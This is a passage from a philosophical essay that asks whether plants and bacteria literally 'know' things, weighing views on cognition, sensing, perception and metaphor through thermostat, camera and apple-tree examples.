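Adams agrees that anticipation would be a sign of cognition, but he thinks the right sort involves representations of the future, and he doubts that the *Lavatera* has these. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that he has confused what the plant does with what explains it. Their reply works for some words, but not for those that depend on how something came about. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a lamp could produce an identical burn. "Know" is also such a word, since a belief that is true by luck is not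 knowledge, however well the person acts on it. So even if the *Lavatera* anticipates the sunrise, Adams can reasonably ask about the mechanism before he agrees that it *knows* where the sun will rise.

Adams's own standard for the mechanism, that cognition takes concepts, is harder to defend. Many animals may not meet it, and Segundo-Ortin and Calvo point out that this would leave most of the behaviour that interests comparative psychologists outside psychology. They prefer enactivism, the view that cognition consists in the flexible ways an organism interacts with its surroundings to maintain itself. They accuse Adams of begging the question against such theories, but simply adopting enactivism begs the question against him too. Enactivism does not clearly favour plants anyway, because some of its supporters think that an organism has little need for cognition if it does not have to move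 about. Segundo-Ortin quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who says more bluntly that if you root yourself in the ground, "you can afford to be stupid."

Plant cells pass electrical pulses along the tissues that carry water and sugar. In the trunk of a papaya tree, these tissues form about 20 nested layers with many cross-connections. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo suggest that such a network could function as a nervous system and change with experience. This is still a hypothesis. Heart muscle is also a network of cells that pass on electrical pulses, and it coordinates a heartbeat without learning or deciding anything.

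The philosopher Jonny Lee, in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, expects this argument to end in stalemate, because each side judges plants by its own theory of cognition. He grants, for the sake of discussion, that nobody has shown plants to have the representations that Adams asks for. He recommends asking instead which of the capacities that psychologists study are found in plants, and how closely the mechanisms resemble those in animals. He compares this with research on viruses, where deciding whether viruses are alive would not show how they resemble cells. Similarly, deciding that plants have no cognition would not show whether peas can learn to associate a fan with light.

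Lee expects to be accused of avoiding the original question. He replies that answering the smaller questions is, in one sense, a way of answering it, and that if cognition has no essence there may be nothing further to find out. This is persuasive for "cognition", a loose label for a mixed collection of abilities, but less so for "know". Philosophers disagree about what the conditions for knowledge are, but they agree that there are some, and a tree that met only some of them would not partly know that winter was coming.

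Adams's description of plants and bacteria therefore fails, but part of his objection still holds. Nobody has found a state in a plant or a bacterium that works like a belief. Someone who says that a tree knows *that* winter is coming, without meaning that it has such a state, is using "knows" in a different sense from the usual one. Popper certainly did so, since he counted false expectations as knowledge. The objection applies less to "knows how", because knowing how to do something may not require belief.

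### Thermostats and river beds

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip responds to a condition, usually correctly, and sets off a suitable action. If that is enough for a bacterium to know that food is increasing, it seems to be enough for the thermostat to know that the room is cold. *Mindless accuracy* (Morgan, 2018) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor as allowing that a good theory of content might apply literally to thermostats. But a state can have content without being knowledge, and most people would rather deny that the bacterium has knowledge than accept that the thermostat does.

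Someone who claims that bacteria have knowledge does not need a sharp line between things that know and things that don't. Everest is a mountain even though no sharp line separates hills from mountains. But there must be some difference between a bacterium and a thermostat that matters to knowledge. A river bed does not remember floods, even though they carve it and its shape steers the water for years afterwards. So a lasting trace of the past that affects the future is not enough for memory.

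| Proposed stopping point | Thermostat | River bed | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps itself going | No, it regulates the room | Slightly, since the current clears away silt that would block the channel | Yes |
| Natural selection gave it a function | No, designers did | No | Yes |
| It learns from its own experience | Only in "learning" models | No, though floods reshape it | No good evidence of associative learning |
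| It can be in error | Yes, but by its owner's standards | No | Yes, by standards that depend on its own survival |

The row on learning is the most surprising. Some thermostats sold since 2011 record when people turn the heating up or down and use this to work out a schedule, so that the house is warm before anyone gets up. An *E. coli* cell has no ability as impressive as this, so if learning were the only test, the thermostat would rank above the bacterium.

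Requiring self-maintenance excludes the thermostat but includes every living thing at every moment, even a dormant seed. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, takes a broadly enactive view but denies that all self-maintenance is cognitive. She adds four requirements for a minimal kind of cognition without consciousness: the organism must combine several signals in a context-dependent way, select flexibly among responses, use information that goes beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole. A modern thermostat arguably meets the first three. It can account for humidity and whether anyone is home, choose between heating and cooling, and use last week's record. It fails the requirement to adjust as a whole mainly because it is not an organism.

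The capacity for error is more promising, provided that it depends on function. A thermostat above a hot lamp leaves the rest of the room cold, and its owner calls this a mistake. Someone who wanted to know when the lamp was on could find that the same device worked perfectly, so the standard comes from the user. When a bar magnet leads a bacterium up into water with too much oxygen, the bacterium is worse off whatever anyone wants. The best stopping point therefore combines two rows of the table, requiring that the system can go wrong by the standard of a function that it has through natural selection.

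This combination has its own difficulties. Certain cells in the human pancreas measure blood sugar and release insulin when it rises. Natural selection gave them that function, and they sometimes get it wrong, but a pancreas does not know anything about sugar. The defender can add that only whole organisms can know things, the same answer that kept digestion from counting as know-how. Another difficulty comes from a variation on a thought experiment by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Suppose a freak accident assembled a perfect copy of an *E. coli* cell out of loose molecules. The copy would swim towards food exactly as the original does, but it would have no selected functions because it would have no evolutionary history. It seems odd that the original could know something the copy could not when both do all the same things.

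Despite these difficulties, the thermostat objection fails as it stands, because a defender can limit knowledge to whole organisms whose detectors have functions shaped by natural selection. But this limit has very little to do with knowledge. It separates living things that detect their surroundings from everything else, and the verb "detect" already describes what those living things do.

### Sensing, registering and perceiving

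Matthen's *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* proposes that an organism senses something if it has organs whose states vary with the circumstances, and if each of those states has the biological function of triggering the organism's normal response. Plants easily meet this definition, and some of what they sense has delayed effects. A pea plant's tendril stays uncoiled if it is rubbed in the dark, but it coils at once when the light comes on, even two hours later.

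According to Matthen, to perceive something an organism must also sense it *as distinct from itself*. A person who hears a squeal outside the window hears it as coming from a place, and could walk towards it or away from it. Matthen thinks that plants have no such impressions, and no use for them because they do not travel. For example, to shut after two touches, the Venus flytrap needs only a short-lived alert state that the first touch switches on. That state does not indicate what object touched the hair or where that object is.

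The same approach explains a more difficult case, in which a root reaches a rock, grows around it, and continues towards richer soil. If the root only grew towards more nutrients, it would get stuck at the rock, since every way around leads through poorer soil at first. Matthen offers two explanations that are simpler than supposing the root has some kind of map. The root also responds to pressure, gravity and moisture, and one of these may lead it along the rock when nutrients do not. And since growing roots constantly sway in small circles, the tip may happen to reach a place where it can start growing towards more nutrients again.

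Matthen contrasts this with an experiment from 1946, in which Edward Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path. They then replaced the maze with paths that fanned out in many directions, and the rats tended to choose one that led straight to the food or close to it. The rats had never taken that route, so they must have learned where the food was and not just a series of turns. No one has shown anything like this in a plant or a bacterium.

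Matthen says at one point that there is no evidence of plants comparing conditions over time, although he has already quoted a study of wheat shoots that reports this. The slip matters little, because an organism can make such comparisons without needing a map, as *E. coli* does when it compares the present with the last few seconds.

Matthen's distinction does not rule out all knowledge, because a person can know things without perceiving anything as separate from themselves. Someone lying in bed with their eyes shut may know that they are cold. But it does limit what a simple organism could know. An *E. coli* cell could not know that food lies ahead, because nothing in the cell represents food as being in a particular place. At most it could know something like "it's getting better". Matthen also warns against inferring that an organism senses *that* it is dark from the fact that it senses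 darkness, since darkness might just make it sleepy. Many arguments for knowledge-that in plants rely on this inference without justification.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perceiving a stimulus from merely registering it. When a friend walks towards you, the image of her on your retina grows, but you do not see her getting bigger because your visual system allows for the distance. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy, and in his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* Burge treats it as the mark of perception. Averaging a stimulus does not count as perception, so a salmon that finds its way home by following the average strength of a smell is only registering it. By this test, Burge writes in a passage quoted by Morgan, "Representational mind begins with bees, spiders, locusts, and preying mantises", which excludes bacteria and plants.

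Morgan replies that digital cameras have constancy too, so if constancy is enough for perception, then cameras perceive. Under a yellowish bulb, white paper reflects much more red light than blue. Many cameras correct for this by treating the scene as grey on average. Suppose the average readings across a picture are 120 for red, 100 for green and 60 for blue, and the readings for the paper are 180, 150 and 90. Scaling each average to 100 changes the paper's readings to 150 for each colour, which is a neutral white or grey. The camera has then recovered information about the paper that was not evident in its raw readings. The correction can also be wrong, since a close-up of red roses is not grey on average and may come out too dull.

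Burge also excludes plants because, he says, no science treats their internal states as accurate or inaccurate. Morgan shows that this is false. Biologists who study daily rhythms write of plants with a "robust and accurate clock" and test what happens when the clock is wrong. They can measure how many hours a plant's clock is off without asking whether the error harms the plant, just as one can ask whether a bird was right about a hawk without asking whether fleeing was wise. This answers a reply Burge could make, that biologists only mean the clock is useful. Morgan concludes that plants have accurate states but no minds. If so, accuracy is another thing that knowledge requires but that is not enough for knowledge.

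Burge's test may also suit some senses better than others. A review of *Origins of Objectivity* raises the objection that his arguments centre too much on vision. In the online discussion *Perceiving Plants*, the philosopher Chauncey Maher makes a similar point about the idea that perception must reach distant things. Taste and touch seem to be ways of perceiving, but they do not reach distant things.

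With these distinctions in place, one can ask what "know" would add.

| Verb | What it requires | Does *E. coli* do this when food increases? |
|---|---|---|
| Register | An internal state that changes with the stimulus | Yes |
| Sense (Matthen) | The state also has the biological function of triggering a response | Yes |
| Perceive (Burge) | Constancy, and not just averaging | No |
| Perceive (Matthen) | Sensing something as distinct from oneself | No |
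| Know that | Being right, for a reason other than luck, and on most accounts believing it | It is often right for the right reason, but nothing shows a belief |

"Know" does add something to "sense". After the freak lightning strike, McGinn's bacterium senses the chemicals but does not know that there is food. But "reliably detects food" marks the same difference without suggesting a belief. If "know" means no more than "reliably detect", it is an unnecessary and rather misleading synonym. If it means more, the extra part is belief or something like it, and the evidence for that is missing. McGinn's word "cognize" postpones this problem without solving it. The linguist Noam Chomsky had already used the word for people's grasp of grammatical rules that they cannot state, to avoid arguing about whether they really know them.

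Kornblith gives the best defence of "know", which is that it groups together reliable capacities in very different creatures and explains how those creatures get by. For bacteria, though, "reliably detect" explains just as much. One contributor to *Plant Minds*, an online discussion, asks what anyone gains by saying that plants have minds as well as saying that they perceive, act and remember. There is no good answer yet to the same question about knowledge-that, so this is the most successful of the four objections. For knowledge-how, "know how" adds something to the plain word "can" only if the organism, unlike Ryle's clock, also corrects itself and improves.

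### Literal talk and figures of speech

Adams suspects that scientists who describe plants in psychological terms are taking what the American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance toward a chess computer predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, which is much easier than studying its circuits or its program. Adams thinks that this way of talking is harmless as a metaphor or a research tool, and is mistaken only when someone means it literally.

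Dennett held that if treating something as a believer reliably predicts its behaviour and picks out patterns that other descriptions miss, then it has beliefs in the only sense that matters. He included thermostats, and said that real belief does not suddenly begin at any point between them and people. So on his view "the bacterium knows where the food is" could be literally true, depending on how well it predicts what the bacterium does.

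Saying that *E. coli* wants food and knows where it is does not predict the cell's behaviour very well. A creature with that desire and knowledge would go straight to the food, whereas *E. coli* wanders. It also swims towards chemicals that it can hardly use. Someone who knows how its receptors and methyl groups work can predict both behaviours. Dennett could credit the cell with a more modest belief, such as that conditions are improving, which fits its behaviour much better. But then the psychological description hardly differs from the chemical one, and it no longer picks out a pattern that the chemical one leaves out.

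The American philosopher Carrie Figdor takes the opposite view to Adams in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). She points out that biologists describe plants and bacteria as deciding, preferring and communicating in ordinary research papers, with no sign that they are joking or have redefined the words. She thinks the simplest reading is that they mean the words literally. In her view, people applied these verbs to human beings first, and scientists can discover that they apply more widely.

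Some of her evidence comes from mathematical models. In one model of human choice, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, which explains why people take longer over difficult choices. The same model fits the behaviour of fruit flies choosing between two strengths of a smell. Flies have brains, so this result does not show that the model applies to plants. The nearest parallel in plants is the experiment in which peas grew more root in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo quote the ecologist Bernhard Schmid's comment that theories of decision-making developed for animals and humans "can be applied to plants".

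A shared equation is weaker evidence than it seems. Savings accounts, for example, can fit the formula for natural selection. The dispute over Rosen's word "model" arose for the same reason. Figdor's examples also support "decide" much better than "know". It is hard to think of a model of *knowing* that scientists developed for people and then found to fit bacteria.

The words "male" and "female" spread from animals to plants through discovery. In 1694 the German botanist Rudolf Jakob Camerarius reported that female plants he had kept away from male ones produced no fertile seed. Talk of male and female plants turned out to be literally true, because pollen plays the part in plants that sperm plays in animals. In 1755 Linnaeus wrote about the "sleep" of plants, meaning the way some of them fold their leaves at night. Botanists still use the word now and then, but folding leaves has little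 in common with what happens in a sleeping animal, and few would insist that plants literally sleep. The two cases differ because of what botanists found out, not because of how sincerely anyone used the words.

A literal claim should also predict something that a metaphor does not. Thale cress plants that grow next to close relatives turn their leaves so that they shade each other less, and mutants without certain light receptors do not. Some researchers have concluded that plants can see. In *Understanding Plant Abilities without Animal Metaphors* (Center for the Study of World Religions), the ecologist Ernesto Gianoli objects to describing plants in animal terms in this way. Plants that have vision should be able to tell shapes apart when the colour and brightness of the light are the same, whereas plants that only detect the colour balance of the light, which leaves alter, should not.

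There is less evidence about "know" than about "decide" or "see", but the neuroscientists Damasio and Damasio (2024) evidently use it literally. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, they write that bacteria and plants have a "strange knowledge" and suggest that the best name for it is "non-conscious knowledge". But they deny that plants or bacteria know that they have sensed anything, and they say that an organism without a nervous system has only a limited ability to represent its situation. They also think that this kind of intelligence belongs more to the species than to the individual. What they call knowledge therefore requires much less than knowledge-that, which needs a state that is about something. Popper also came to use the word literally, but his defence, which appeals to homology, does not work for trees.

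Everyday speech is weak evidence that "know" is a metaphor when applied to plants. "Anna and her dog both know that dinner is coming" is a normal sentence, whereas "Anna and her apple tree both know that winter is coming" sounds like a joke. That may be because "know" has a different meaning for trees, or because most listeners think the second sentence is false, in which case "know" could still be literal.

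The metaphor objection is the weakest of the four. Popper and the Damasios meant their claims literally, so the question is whether they were right. Figdor's argument does not show that they were right, because it is about what scientists mean, and scientists can mean something literally and be mistaken. Eighteenth-century chemists literally meant that burning wood gives off phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

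### Is the dispute only about words?

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Without the word "know", much of the disagreement between Popper and Adams would disappear, because they could agree that an apple tree prepares for winter in response to a sign that winter is coming, that it inherited this response, and that it is not aware of any of this.

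Some of the dispute would remain. Adams would still say that nothing in the tree is true or false in the way a belief is, and Millikan would disagree. Experimenters would still have questions to answer, such as whether a plant can use one stored trace for several purposes, or whether peas can learn by association. A result on either question would make the word "know" easier or harder to justify, though it would not force anyone to use it.

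Even the part of the dispute that is about words may matter, because words serve purposes. The British philosopher Edward Craig argued in 1990 that people developed the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. He distinguished an informant, who can tell you something, from a mere source of information, such as a tree whose rings you count. A tree in bud is a source of information about the spring. If Craig is right, calling it a knower wrongly groups it with informants. But the concept may now extend beyond its original purpose, since people readily say that a dog knows things it could never tell them.

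Lee thinks that psychological language about plants is valuable mainly because it suggests experiments. Gagliano and colleagues arguably looked for associative learning in peas because they thought of plants in psychological terms. The language also brought the standards of animal psychology, so critics could say exactly which controls were missing. Florka (2025), in the master's thesis *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, warns that the language could also hinder research. If researchers count every complex response as cognition, they will look for its biological basis in features that all living things share, and they will learn little about what makes animals with minds different. Both effects are possible, and Rosciglione's procedure guards against the problem Florka describes without giving up the benefit Lee describes. She describes what the organism does, then identifies the mechanism, and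 only then asks whether a psychological word is justified.

The choice of word can also matter to a fruit grower. Apple trees generally need a long spell of cold before their buds open, and after that they respond to warmth. A grower who thinks the tree knows when winter is over has a reason to trust it, but one who thinks it responds to cold followed by warmth will see that a mild February could bring the blossom out weeks before the last frost, and will get frost protection ready.
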